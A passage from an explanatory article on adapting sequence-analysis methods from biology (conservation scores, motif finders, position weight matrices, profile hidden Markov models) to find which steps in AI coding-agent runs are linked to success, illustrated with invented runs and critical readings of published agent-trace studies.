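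Capra and Singh (2007), in *Predicting functionally important residues from sequence conservation*, proposed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both the column and the background with their average, *r* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

JS = ½ RE(*p*, *r*) + ½ RE(*q*, *r*)

Jensen-Shannon divergence always lies between 0 and 1, whereas relative entropy has no fixed upper limit. Capra and Singh penalise gaps by multiplying a column's score by the share of rows that have an event there, and they ignore columns with more than 30% gaps. The table's scores for both measures include the gap penalty, but the table keeps all the columns for comparison.

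| Column | Runs with the event | Information score | Relative entropy | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: S | 5 | 0.66 | 1.86 | 0.45 |
| 2: R | 8 | 1.00 | 2.55 | 0.65 |
| 3: S | 1 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4: P | 6 | 0.71 | 2.23 | 0.53 |
| 5: E | 8 | 1.00 | 2.23 | 0.59 |
| 6: T | 1 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 7: E | 2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 8: T | 8 | 1.00 | 2.38 | 0.62 |
| 9: U | 8 | 1.00 | 2.55 | 0.65 |

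The information score is higher for an event that occurs in one run out of eight than for P, which occurs in six, because the score counts shared gaps as agreement. With relative entropy, P and the main E column tie to two decimal places. But P isn't a necessary step, since B1 and C1 succeeded without it, and it scores as high as E only because it is rarer. Jensen-Shannon divergence ranks P below all four full columns.

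The choice of background affects these results too. Here it comes from the successful runs, so repeating a step raises its background frequency and often lowers its score. The auditor could instead use frequencies from all runs, or from runs on other tasks. Capra and Singh took their background from a large collection of proteins, although they found a separate background for each alignment did slightly better.

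### How well the scores find working parts of proteins

Capra and Singh tested seven scores on positions whose function biologists already knew. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen functional position scores higher than a randomly chosen other position. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Type of position | Shannon entropy | Relative entropy | Jensen-Shannon |
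|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic sites, which carry out a chemical reaction | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Positions close to a molecule that the protein binds | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Surfaces where two proteins meet | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The scores work well for catalytic sites but are barely better than guessing for the surfaces between proteins. Even a score with a high AUC can produce many false alarms, because functional positions are rare. Capra and Singh's best method, which also considered neighbouring columns, found just over half of the catalytic sites while wrongly flagging 2% of other positions. *A comparative study of conservation and variation scores* (Johansson and Toh, 2010) used data in which 1.3% of positions were catalytic. At that frequency, a method with those error rates would flag about three other positions for every catalytic site it found. Some of those positions might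 be important for another reason, such as holding the protein in shape.

Johansson and Toh compared 25 scores on 455 alignments, and five of the six best scores used a background. A search limited to columns that were identical in every sequence would have missed 40% of the catalytic sites. Most scores also changed with the number of sequences, and Johansson and Toh advise against comparing scores from different alignments. A step's higher score on one task than on another therefore doesn't show that it matters more there.

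These accuracy figures show that the same score can be informative about one kind of function and nearly useless for another. The figures themselves don't apply to agents, because agent runs vary for different reasons than proteins do.

### Loops, flexible order and different strategies

Agents often repeat steps, such as running the same test several times without changing the code, an example given by Bouzenia and Pradel. If a series of steps occurs twice in one run and once in another, an alignment program may split the single occurrence and match its halves to different repetitions. Steps that can happen at any of several points in a run cause similar errors.

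Bose and van der Aalst measure such errors with a misalignment score. For each occurrence of a chosen pattern, the score counts how many repetitions away its partner is, and adds one if part of the pattern faces a gap or an unrelated event. They tested the score on eight traces that repeated one four-step pattern, with a single movable activity in between. The first alignment scored 53. Shifting events to the left, into columns that already contained the same label, reduced the score to 46. When they removed the movable activity, realigned the rest and put the activity back, the score fell to zero.

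In *Evaluation of Trace Alignment Quality and its Application in Medical Process Mining*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested such measures on 33 emergency examinations of injured patients. They compared a reference alignment with ten others that contained between 5 and 61 errors. A version of the misalignment score that covers all frequent patterns had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of errors. The information score, averaged over all columns, had a correlation of only −0.26. A high average conservation score is therefore poor evidence that the alignment is right.

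A score can't replace reading the traces, because the reference alignment, which another program had generated, was questionable. In two cases, someone had begun the examination before the full team arrived, and the assigned examiner then started again. The reference matched steps from an ordinary case to these unusual ones. The alignment with five "errors" matched the ordinary case's steps to those of the majority, which fitted what had happened better.

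Collapsing repeats before aligning can remove loops. In *When Process Mining Meets Bioinformatics*, Bose and van der Aalst replace recurring series of activities with single symbols, which shortens one trace from 14 events to 6. In the invented data, collapsing EE to E and ETET to ET makes A4 identical to A1 and A6 identical to A3, and columns 6 and 7 disappear. But this hides that A6 needed a second attempt, so the auditor should record the number of repetitions separately. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) presents a training method that instead removes invalid steps and steps without effect before comparing failed runs with a successful one.

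Bose and van der Aalst also leave out very long traces, because an alignment has at least as many columns as its longest trace. In one log, traces averaged 47 activities but five had more than 250. Leaving out traces is riskier when searching for necessary steps, because an unusual successful run may be the only one without a step that all the others share, and removing it would make that step look necessary.

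When the order of steps is flexible, the auditor can use a partial order, which records only the orderings that hold in every run. In the invented successes, reading and any searching always come before the first edit, but their order relative to each other varies. With a partial order, the auditor would count S once, in six runs, instead of splitting it between two columns. *ProcessGAN*, a system for generating artificial process data, uses a simpler version for its diagrams, in which the consensus sequence forms the main line and parallel activities branch off from it.

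Runs that follow different strategies may have no sensible common alignment. Bose and van der Aalst therefore group similar traces first and align each group separately. Applied to agents, this gives each strategy its own set of conserved steps, but each set is based on fewer runs. A step conserved within one group is at most necessary for that strategy. The groups may also reflect lineages rather than strategies. The six successes from lineage A would probably form one group, and P would have a full column in their alignment, perhaps only because of an inherited habit.

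## Finding short patterns in runs that do not align

Two runs can follow different strategies and still share a short routine, such as editing a file and testing it straight away. If the routine comes early in one run and late in the other, aligning the whole runs may not match up the two occurrences. Biologists have the same difficulty finding where transcription factors bind. These proteins switch genes on or off by binding to short stretches of DNA. A binding site can lie almost anywhere in a long region, and its letters vary a little from site to site. Programs called motif finders search for such patterns without aligning the rest of the sequence.

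### Position weight matrices

Most motif finders describe a motif with a position weight matrix, a table with a row for each label and a column for each position. The entry for label *a* at position *j* is

*w*ₐⱼ = log₂(*p*ₐⱼ / *q*ₐ)

where *p*ₐⱼ is the label's frequency at that position of the motif and *q*ₐ is its background frequency. A window is any stretch of consecutive events as long as the motif. Its score is the sum of the entries for its events, and a positive score means that the motif explains the window better than the background does.

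In the invented data, every successful run contains an edit followed directly by a test. The event before the first such pair is P in five runs, and E, R and S in one run each. The table shows the matrix for these eight windows, using the 47 events in the successful runs as the background. Each column also includes one imaginary observation, divided among the labels in proportion to the background. Without it, a label that never occurred at a position would score minus infinity there.

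| Label | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −0.03 | −3.17 | −3.17 |
| R | −0.39 | −3.17 | −3.17 |
| P | 2.16 | −3.17 | −3.17 |
| E | −0.66 | 2.10 | −3.17 |
| T | −3.17 | −3.17 | 2.25 |
| U | −3.17 | −3.17 | −3.17 |

The window PET scores 6.51, so it is about 91 times as likely under the motif as under the background. C1's version, SET, still scores 4.32, and the failed run C2 has the same score because it contains the same three events.

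The matrix treats positions as independent, which can be a poor fit for agents. If half the runs search and then read (SR) and the other half read and then search (RS), a matrix built from both will score SS and RR about as highly as SR and RS, although no agent searched twice or read twice in a row.

### Searching for an unknown motif

This matrix was easy to build because the location of the motif in each run was already known. Usually the auditor knows neither the locations nor the matrix, and needs each to find the other. Bailey and Elkan (1994), in *Fitting a Mixture Model by Expectation Maximization to Discover Motifs in Biopolymers*, solved this by improving both in turn. Their method is the basis of MEME, a widely used motif finder:

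1. Choose a motif width, a starting matrix and a value for *λ*, the share of windows that contain the motif.
2. For every window, calculate the probability that it is an occurrence of the motif, *z* = *λM* / (*λM* + (1 − *λ*)*B*). Here *M* is the window's probability under the motif and *B* its probability under the background.
3. Rebuild the matrix from all the windows, counting each one in proportion to its *z*. Re-estimate the background from the remainder, and set *λ* to the average *z*.
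4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matrix stops changing.

The eight invented successes contain 31 windows of three events. With the matrix above and *λ* = 8/31, *z* is 97% for PET and 0.4% for SRP, so PET gets almost full weight in the next round and SRP almost none.

The method can settle on a mediocre motif because each round only improves on the last one. *Unsupervised Learning of Multiple Motifs in Biopolymers Using Expectation Maximization* (Bailey and Elkan, 1995) therefore takes its starting points from stretches that occur in the data. To find further motifs, MEME reduces the weight of the windows that match the first motif and searches again.

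Lawrence, Altschul and colleagues (1993), in *Detecting Subtle Sequence Signals*, used chance to escape from mediocre solutions. Their method, Gibbs sampling, works like this:

1. Pick a random window in each run.
2. Set one run aside, and build a matrix from the chosen windows of the others.
3. Calculate *M*/*B* for every window in the run that was set aside.
4. Pick one of those windows at random, with probability proportional to *M*/*B*.
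5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, setting aside a different run each time, and keep the best set of windows.

At first the choices are almost arbitrary. Once a few windows happen to contain the same real motif, the matrix starts to give that motif higher scores in the other runs too.

This basic version assumes that every run contains the motif exactly once. That is a bad assumption for an auditor looking for necessary steps, because a run without the motif still contributes its closest window, which hides the evidence that the step is unnecessary. The auditor should use one of the MEME settings that allow a run to contain no occurrence.

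### Background models and control sets

A motif finder nearly always returns a motif, even from random data. A motif's E-value is the number of equally strong motifs expected in a random data set of the same size. An E-value of 0.01 is fairly convincing, but with an E-value of 1, random data would produce such a motif about once per search. For simple patterns, an auditor can estimate the E-value by multiplying a pattern's p-value by the number of patterns examined.

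The E-value depends on the background model, which defines "random". The eight successes contain 39 pairs of adjacent events, and nine of these are ET. If events were independent, we would expect only 1.6, so any longer pattern that includes ET looks surprising too. If the background keeps the frequencies of pairs, the search finds only longer patterns that are more common than those frequencies would produce.

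An auditor could also compare successful runs with failed ones using STREME (Bailey, 2021), which looks for motifs that are more common in one set of sequences than in a control set. When the runs in both sets are similar in length, STREME uses Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would divide a motif's occurrences at least this unevenly.

In the invented data, ET occurs in all eight successes and one of the four failures. If ET were unrelated to success, the chance of finding it in all eight successes would be 9/495, or 0.018. But six labels can form 36 pairs, so the E-value is about 0.65. Twelve runs are too few to show that even this pattern is linked to success.

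MEME Suite's *STREME Tutorial* says control sequences should be about as long as the main ones, because a longer sequence has more chances to contain any given motif. STREME shortens the controls if they are longer on average. This is risky when the controls are failed agent runs, which are often longer than successful ones. Cutting off their endings would remove final tests and submissions, so those steps would then seem typical of success.

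STREME calculates its p-values on sequences that it held back from the search, and needs at least 50 main sequences for them to be accurate. If there is no control set, it shuffles the main sequences to make one. The documentation for *runStreme*, which runs STREME from R, says that shuffled controls often give worse motifs than real ones and suggests MEME for smaller data sets.

### How well motif finders work in biology

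*Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* (Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues, 2025) compared ten motif finders, including MEME and STREME, on data for 394 human proteins. Most of the proteins had no well-established motif, so the researchers judged each motif by how well it identified bound DNA in data the program had not used, often from another type of experiment. They found experiments with consistent motifs for only 236 of the proteins.

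When a program reported several motifs, the first was the best of its top three in about 75% of cases. For Dimont and ChIPMunk, the figure was 90% to 95%. The comparison may overstate their advantage, because their own developers ran them, while MEME was run by people who had not developed it. Dimont's best motifs had a median AUC above 0.85 on human genomic DNA. But motifs learned from artificial DNA typically scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on genomic DNA than motifs learned from genomic DNA. Motifs learned from agent runs in one scaffold may likewise work less well on runs in another.

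The researchers also had to remove "passenger" motifs, which turned up in many independent experiments and had nothing to do with the protein under study. The equivalent in agent runs is a step that the scaffold forces on every run. The researchers could not recognise a good motif by its information content, which measures how strongly its positions favour particular letters. Being nearly identical in every run is therefore not a reason for an auditor to trust a pattern more.

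Discriminative finders can miss long, variable motifs. Reid and Wernisch (2014), in *STEME*, tested a faster relative of MEME on 13 sets of binding data from mouse stem cells, and it found motifs of this kind that two discriminative programs missed.

### Exact patterns in agent runs

Researchers who study agents mostly count exact patterns instead. The simplest is the n-gram, a series of *n* consecutive events. Bouzenia and Pradel tried lengths of four to six and chose four, which gave the richest set of recurring patterns. For one agent, RepairAgent, successful runs alternated between writing fixes and exploring or explaining, whereas failed runs often contained one attempted fix after another. But eight categories can form 4,096 different 4-grams, and they had only about ten successful runs per agent, so one or two unusual runs can make a pattern look typical of success. Bouzenia and Pradel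 also say that their analysis does not establish causes.

PrefixSpan, another exact method, allows other events between those in a pattern. It finds every event that occurs in at least a chosen number of runs, then searches the part of each run after that event's first occurrence for the next event in the same way. If a pattern must occur in all eight invented successes, PrefixSpan returns 15 patterns, which are R…E…T…U and the shorter patterns it contains. Oderinwale found that byte-pair encoding told agents apart better than PrefixSpan did.

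Exact methods treat PET, SET, RET and EET as four unrelated patterns, so each has fewer occurrences than the single motif that a matrix would describe. But a program can check every possible pattern. Four labels give only 64 patterns of three events (trigrams), and the auditor knows how many comparisons to correct for. Exact counting is probably the better choice for such a small alphabet.

*Inferring Hierarchical Motifs from Execution Traces* (Alimadadi, Mesbah and Pattabiraman, 2018) combines exact and flexible matching to help programmers understand web applications. Its tool, Sabalan, records the functions an application calls, then looks for exact matches of two or more calls between the new trace and earlier ones. It extends each match in both directions with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, a variant of Needleman-Wunsch that aligns only the most similar stretches of two sequences. In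 one example, a registration form shows an extra menu to students. Sabalan treats the versions with and without the menu as one motif with an optional step, whereas an n-gram miner would treat them as separate patterns.

Sabalan found an average of eight motifs, each about four members long, on seven applications with 7 to 20 earlier traces each. Fourteen graduate students then answered questions about one application. Those using Sabalan scored 87.8% on average, compared with 50.5% for those using the browser's own developer tools, with no significant difference in speed. Sabalan could probably also help auditors read long agent traces, but it has no background model and doesn't compare successes with failures, so its motifs are only patterns that recur.

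### The plan-explore-plan pattern

*Your Agent Has a Genome*, by Sidi Deng, reports that the trigram plan-explore-plan (PXP in the paper's four-letter alphabet) seems to lower an agent's chance of success. Deng interprets it as an agent going back and forth between planning and exploring without acting. The paper's 347 runs all came from one model in one system over eight days, and 321 of them (92.5%) succeeded.

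| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with PXP | 35 | 7 | 83.3% |
| Runs without PXP | 286 | 19 | 93.8% |

A chi-square test on these numbers gives χ² = 5.80 and p = 0.016. Yates's correction for small counts raises p to 0.036. Either value would be below the usual threshold of 0.05 and count as significant if PXP were the only pattern tested. But with 64 possible trigrams, we would expect about one p-value as low as 0.016 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, requires p to be below 0.0008.

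That correction is strict, because trigrams overlap and some never occur in these runs. But correcting for only the 15 most common trigrams still gives a p-value of 0.24. PXP may still be harmful, and at the same success rates, about 680 runs would be enough to pass the strict threshold. Deng estimates that reliable trigram analysis takes around 1,500 runs.

The evidence about planning in general is stronger. The share of planning steps had a correlation of −0.256 with success (p < 0.0001), which remains significant after correction for 64 tests. Failed runs were shorter, so a single plan takes up a larger share of them, but they also contained more planning steps, about 1.7 per run compared with 1.0 in successful runs. The direction of cause is unclear. The label P includes re-planning after an error, so frequent planning may be a sign that a run is already going wrong.

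Deng also reports that all 20 runs in which the agent executed something and then verified it succeeded. At the overall success rate of 92.5%, 20 runs would all succeed by chance 21% of the time (0.925²⁰). That chance falls below 5% only when a pattern occurs in at least 39 runs and all of them succeed. All 10 runs with execute-execute-verify also succeeded, but they are among the same 20. In 246 of the 347 runs, a monitoring program called Governor could instruct the agent to verify its work, so the agent may not have chosen every verification itself.

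### What replicated on SWE-agent

Deng then applied the alphabet to 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, mostly with a single Llama model. The agent resolved the issue in 338 of them. Deng could not test PXP because the adapter assigns no planning labels, but concludes that two other findings replicated, long stretches of exploration and a lack of verification after edits.

| | Resolved | Unresolved |
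|---|---|---|
| Edits followed directly by verification | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| Longest stretch of exploration, on average | 4.8 steps | 11.0 steps |
| Average length of run | 16.0 steps | 30.1 steps |

With this many runs, such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The exploration result is hardly a replication, though. In the original data, runs with three exploration steps in a row succeeded 94.4% of the time, slightly more often than average. Long stretches of exploration were common in both systems but were associated with failure only in SWE-agent. Unresolved runs were also nearly twice as long as resolved ones, which gave them more room for a long stretch.

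The verification result depends partly on the labels, because the adapter counts submission as verification. Resolved runs averaged about seven edits, so a submission straight after the last edit could account for up to 15 of the 54 percentage points, compared with about 8 of the 28 in unresolved runs. The paper's discussion section gives different figures for the same comparison, 28.1% and 13.5%, but in both versions the rate is about twice as high in resolved runs.

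Some patterns of four events differed even more. Four edits in a row (EEEE) occurred on average 0.82 times per resolved run and 4.90 times per unresolved run, a ratio of 0.17. But longer runs have more windows, and the ratio per window is about 0.35. A few runs can also dominate these averages, because a single streak of 50 edits contains 47 overlapping copies of EEEE. Counting the runs that contain the pattern at least once is safer.

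Oderinwale counted runs in this way and found a similar association in another scaffold, Moatless. Runs with at least five consecutive edits failed 80% of the time, compared with 59% for runs without such a streak. Difficult tasks could cause both the long streaks and the failures.

### Checking a search against chance

An auditor can measure how many patterns a search finds when there is nothing to find:

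1. Set aside some of the runs before looking for patterns.
2. Search the remaining runs, and give each pattern a score.
3. Create 1,000 artificial data sets that have the same run lengths and roughly the same pair frequencies but are otherwise random. Repeat the whole search on each.
4. Keep only the patterns that score higher than the best pattern in at least 95% of the artificial sets.
5. Test those patterns on the runs set aside in step 1, correcting only for the number of patterns still under test.

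For step 3, biologists usually shuffle each sequence. MEME Suite offers a shuffle for STREME that preserves the frequencies of short words, including pairs. But agent runs can be too short for this. SRPETU can't be rearranged without changing its pairs, and the same is true of all twelve invented runs. The auditor can instead pool the pair frequencies of all the runs and generate new runs from them, drawing each event according to how often it follows the previous one.

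This procedure tests whether a pattern is more common than expected by chance. To test whether the pattern is linked to success, the auditor should shuffle the outcomes and leave the events alone. For Deng's data, each round would assign the 26 failures to random runs and record the lowest p-value among all the trigrams. The corrected p-value for PXP would be the share of rounds in which that lowest value is 0.016 or less, which would account for the overlap between trigrams. *Circular stable intronic RNAs possess distinct biological features*, a study of RNA in bladder cancer, used a similar check on its motif search, pooling the main and control sequences and dividing them at random ten times.

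The runs set aside in step 1 should come from different tasks and, if possible, different lineages. Otherwise a habit that one model repeats on every task will pass the final test as easily as a useful step. The runs must also be new to the analysis. Deng first noticed PXP in 92 early runs and then tested it on all 347, which probably include those 92. Testing it only on the later runs would have been a single planned comparison that needed no correction for the other 63 trigrams.

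## Profile hidden Markov models of successful runs

A position weight matrix has a fixed length, so it can't allow for a missing or extra event. Pairwise alignment allows gaps, but usually with the same penalty everywhere in the run. A profile hidden Markov model (profile HMM) combines the two by recording which labels are typical at each position of an alignment, how often runs skip that position, and how often they add events after it. According to the *HMMER User's Guide* (Eddy, 2023), Krogh, Haussler and colleagues introduced these models in the 1990s, when they noticed a parallel between protein profiles and speech recognition. HMMER is a widely used program for building profile HMMs and searching with them.

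### States and probabilities

A Markov model moves from state to state, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model, we see the events that the states produce but not the states themselves. A profile HMM has three kinds of state for each main column of an alignment:

- A match state produces one event, usually the column's typical label.
- An insert state produces an extra event after the column, and can repeat.
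- A delete state produces nothing, so the run skips the column.

Emission probabilities give the chance that a match or insert state produces each label. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to the next. Several paths through the states can produce the same run, and each aligns the run to the profile differently.

A profile HMM can be trained on unaligned sequences, but Eddy's 1998 review, *Profile hidden Markov models*, recommends starting from a finished alignment where possible, because training programs easily get stuck on a poor solution. Each row of the alignment then determines a path through the model. According to a University of Washington course handout, an event in a main column comes from the match state, an event in any other column comes from an insert state, and a gap in a main column means a delete state. The probabilities are estimated from the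 counts of these emissions and transitions, plus pseudocounts, which are imaginary observations like the one added to the position weight matrix.

### A profile of the eight successes

A common rule is to treat a column as a main column if more than half of the runs have an event there. In the alignment of the eight invented successes, six columns qualify: S, R, P, E, T and U. The remaining events are insertions, namely C1's S, which comes after reading, and the extra edits and test that A4 and A6 needed before their final test.

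All eight runs have a T in the test column. With one pseudocount for each of the six labels, the column's match state emits T with probability (8 + 1)/(8 + 6) = 9/14. If the background gives every label a probability of 1/6, a T there scores log₂(9/14 ÷ 1/6) = 1.95 bits. Six runs have a P in the reproduction column, so its match state emits P with probability 7/12, for a score of 1.81 bits. The last column of the table shows how much skipping the step lowers the score of an otherwise typical run. This calculation also uses the transition probabilities, with one pseudocount for each possible move.

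| Column | Runs with the event | Emission probability | Score of the event | Bits lost by skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | 6/11 | 1.71 | 2.5 |
| R | 8 | 9/14 | 1.95 | 5.5 |
| P | 6 | 7/12 | 1.81 | 4.0 |
| E | 8 | 9/14 | 1.95 | 5.7 |
| T | 8 | 9/14 | 1.95 | 6.1 |
| U | 8 | 9/14 | 1.95 | 6.0 |

P and T have almost the same emission scores. They differ mainly in their transitions, because two runs skipped P and none skipped T. These numbers are not evidence that either step matters, because the profile contains no failed runs and P may still be only a habit of lineage A. The small differences among R, E, T and U come from the neighbouring columns and the pseudocounts.

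Gap costs that vary by position are the main advance over a fixed scoring matrix. In this profile, an extra event costs 2.2 bits between the edit and the test, where two successful agents needed more work, but 4.8 bits between the test and the submission, where none did. An insertion of *x* events contributes

log₂ *t*(match → insert) + (*x* − 1) log₂ *t*(insert → insert) + log₂ *t*(insert → match)

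to the score, where *t* is a transition probability. Eddy's review points out that these costs can't be set arbitrarily. If someone tuned ordinary gap penalties to give the example sequences the highest possible score, the best choice would be to make gaps free, and the alignments would be terrible. In a profile HMM, the probabilities of leaving a state add up to one, so making insertions cheaper makes it more expensive to go without one.

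This flexibility requires a lot of data. Even this small profile has 67 free probabilities, estimated from 47 events, and many of the estimates come from pseudocounts alone. HMMER and similar programs use more refined pseudocounts based on patterns typical of protein alignments. An auditor could similarly base pseudocounts on runs from other tasks.

### Aligning and scoring a new run

The score of a run *x* is a log-odds score, which compares its probability under the profile with its probability under the background:

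score = log₂ [Pr(*x* | profile) / Pr(*x* | background)]

The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable path. It fills in a table much as Needleman-Wunsch does, but with three values per cell, one for each kind of state. For event *i* in the match state of column *j*, the value is

*M*(*j*, *i*) = log₂ [*e*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] + the largest of:

- *M*(*j* − 1, *i* − 1) + log₂ *t*(match → match)
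- *I*(*j* − 1, *i* − 1) + log₂ *t*(insert → match)
- *D*(*j* − 1, *i* − 1) + log₂ *t*(delete → match)

Here *e*ⱼ is the emission probability in column *j*, *q* is the background frequency, and *I* and *D* are the values for the insert and delete states. The forward algorithm fills in the same table but sums the probabilities of all paths instead of keeping only the best one.

When we built the profile, for example, we treated the S in run C1 (RSETU) as an insertion and the missing P as a deletion. The Viterbi algorithm instead puts the S in the reproduction column as a mismatch, because that path is about 4.5 times as probable. HMMER couldn't use our original path, since its profiles have no direct transition between insert and delete states. An auditor who looked only at the best alignment might conclude that the agent searched the code as a substitute for reproducing the bug, but that alignment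 accounts for only 64% of the total probability. C1's Viterbi score is 2.6 bits, and its forward score, which includes all the alignments, is 3.3 bits.

Eddy (2008) notes in *A Probabilistic Model of Local Sequence Alignment That Simplifies Statistical Significance Estimation* that forward scores clearly outperform Viterbi scores in protein searches. The advantage is greatest for distantly related sequences, whose alignment is most uncertain.

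The table ranks the twelve runs by Viterbi score, which is easier to trace back to individual steps.

| Run | Sequence | Outcome | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A5 | SRPETU | success | 7.9 |
| A4 | SRPEETU | success | 5.7 |
| A3 | RPETU | success | 5.4 |
| A8 | SRPEEU | failure | 4.7 |
| B1 | SRETU | success | 3.9 |
| C1 | RSETU | success | 2.6 |
| C2 | RSETU | failure | 2.6 |
| A7 | SRPEU | failure | 1.9 |
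| A6 | RPETETU | success | 1.6 |
| B2 | SREU | failure | −2.1 |

A6 succeeded and was used to build the profile, but it scores lower than three of the four failures because it skipped the search and needed a second attempt. A8 never ran a test, but it scores higher than three successful runs because its second edit fills the test column as a mismatch, which lowers the score less than leaving the column empty. The score measures how typical a run is of the successes, so an unusual run can score low even if it succeeds.

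The ranking is still useful for choosing which runs to read first. The auditor can also find the stage at which a run departs from the profile. *On the necessity of dissecting sequence similarity scores into segment-specific contributions* splits HMMER scores into a sum of emission and transition terms, plus a constant. Splitting A7's score this way shows that A7 matches the typical run up to the edit and then loses 6.1 bits by skipping the test.

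### How HMMER calculates an E-value

To judge whether a score is high, HMMER estimates how often random sequences would score as well. Eddy's 2008 paper proposes that Viterbi scores of random sequences follow a Gumbel distribution, a curve that often describes the highest of many random values:

Pr(score > *s*) = 1 − exp(−e^(−*λ*(*s* − *μ*)))

The parameter *μ* sets the location of the curve, and *λ* sets how quickly it falls. Eddy conjectured that *λ* always equals ln 2, or 0.6931, for scores in bits. Each additional bit then roughly halves the probability of a high score. Eddy tested this on 9,318 protein profiles, with 100,000 random sequences for each, and the fitted values of *λ* averaged 0.6928. The probability of the highest forward scores falls at the same rate. HMMER therefore only has to estimate the location of each curve, and 200 short random sequences are enough to do this.

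To get the E-value, HMMER multiplies this probability by the number of sequences searched, as PyHMMER's *Bitscore, P-values & E-values* explains.

These E-values may be unreliable for agent runs. The profiles that departed most from the conjecture were very short, with five and nine positions, and the invented example has six. Nearly identical training sequences also caused problems, because they produce scores that rise in steps. The results are also for local alignment, in which only part of the sequence has to match part of the profile, while an auditor will often want to align the whole run. When Eddy required the whole profile to match, the scores approached the predicted curve only under extreme conditions.

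The random background is a bigger problem. Each event in a random sequence is drawn independently, so almost any real attempt at the task would score higher than the background, including a failed one. A tiny E-value would show only that the agent did not act at random. Comparing the score with those of real runs that were not used to build the profile would be more informative.

### Comparing a success profile with a failure profile

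Eddy suggests replacing the random background with a better model of unrelated sequences. For agents, the natural replacement is a second profile built from failed runs:

score = log₂ [Pr(*x* | success profile) / Pr(*x* | failure profile)]

The background cancels out, so this is the difference between the run's two log-odds scores. A positive score means the run looks more like the successes.

We can fit the four invented failures to the same six columns. Running a test between the edit and the submission then adds 3.0 bits in favour of success, and skipping it adds 3.2 bits in favour of failure. A reproduction script adds only 1.6 bits in favour of success, and skipping it adds only 0.7 bits in favour of failure. Comparing successes with failures therefore distinguishes these two steps, although their emission scores were almost the same in the success profile.

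Twelve runs are far too few to rely on, though, and unequal group sizes can bias the result. All twelve agents submitted their work, yet emitting U adds 0.36 bits in favour of success. Its probability is 9/14 in the success profile but only 5/10 in the failure profile, because the pseudocounts affect the smaller group more. The auditor can avoid this by scaling the pseudocounts to the number of runs, and should test the score on runs not used to build either profile. No comparison of profiles can separate C1 from C2, because one succeeded and the other failed with the same sequence.

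### Linear order and mixed strategies

A profile HMM moves from left to right and can't return to an earlier column, so it has to treat a loop as a series of insertions. In the example, each further round of editing and testing lowers the score by another 3.2 bits. An agent that fixes the bug on its fifth attempt would get a very low score, although testing and trying again may be why it succeeded.

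Like a position weight matrix, a profile HMM misses links between distant steps. According to Eddy's review, HMMs can't handle such links efficiently. Suppose agents that write a reproduction script always run it again at the end, while the others run the existing tests. A profile could learn how common each step is, but not that the first choice determines the second.

As with alignments, one remedy is to separate the strategies, building a profile for each and scoring a new run against all of them. Biologists do this with Pfam, a library of profiles for protein families. Eddy's review also shows that each added profile helps less as a library grows. When Pfam went from 175 to 806 profiles, the share of a roundworm's predicted proteins that it recognised rose from about 27% to about 42%. A few common strategies might likewise cover many agent runs, while rare ones would have too few runs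 for a reliable profile.

Profile HMMs also assume that the sequences are independent. HMMER partly compensates by giving less weight to closely related sequences, but in the example each of the six successes from lineage A counts as much as B1 or C1.

### A comparison on meeting records

Kim and Rudin (2013), in *Learning About Meetings*, compared a profile HMM with a method that allows loops, using records of 95 meetings in which teams of four designed a remote control. The meetings averaged 130 events, and the alphabet had four labels: positive assessment, negative assessment, positive social remark and negative social remark.

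Their method learns a template, a short series of labels with arrows forward and sometimes back. A meeting can start anywhere in the template and follow any path. For example, the template A-B-C with an arrow from C back to A fits ABCABC, BCABCA and BC equally well, whereas a profile HMM would need insertions or deletions for at least some of them. The program searches for the template that needs the fewest edits to match the meetings, with a penalty for each additional label and a smaller penalty for each backward arrow.

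Of 95 searches, each started from a different meeting, 98% led to the same template or a simple path through it. In this template, positive assessments occur next to both friendly remarks and negative assessments, but friendly remarks and negative assessments rarely occur next to each other. Only 141 of the 1,475 friendly remarks were adjacent to a negative assessment.

The profile HMMs did not recover this pattern. Kim and Rudin tried lengths of 3, 5, 10 and 20, and the longer models soon settled into repeated positive assessments. One would expect this if meetings have no fixed order, because each column would then contain a mixture of labels and show only the most common one.

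The comparison is limited because Kim and Rudin judged the results by reading them and reported only the most likely label for each match state, omitting the transition probabilities. A simple Markov chain, which records how often each label follows each other label, did contain the pattern in its four highest probabilities. The difficulty therefore seems to come from forcing the meetings into a linear sequence, and agent runs with a lot of free exploration could cause the same problem.

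### Finite-state machines learned from agent traces

Two projects from 2026 learn finite-state machines from the traces of language model agents. A finite-state machine is a set of states joined by arrows, and a run can return to the same state any number of times, so loops and branches need no special treatment. Neither project fits a profile HMM, so they leave open how well one would describe these traces. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) includes ordinary hidden Markov models among its baselines, which lack the column-by-column structure of a profile. Patil and colleagues' Align-RUDDER uses a profile for reinforcement learning agents, but it is a scoring matrix rather than a full HMM.

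*Automata from Agent Traces* covers twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 traces each, from coding to customer service. Its program arranges the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ, and then merges equivalent states. For 2,000 SWE-agent runs, merging reduced 59,510 states to 25. The resulting state machine has one state per label, so its state reflects only the latest event. It therefore can't distinguish a first test from a test after a failed fix, though an alignment can.

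Successful and failed runs both fit the machine almost perfectly, and fit predicted the outcome no better than guessing (an AUC near 0.50). This is unsurprising, because the machine was learned from both groups. A machine learned only from the eight invented successes would reject A7, A8 and B2, because no successful agent submitted straight after an edit, but it would still accept A6's loop without penalty.

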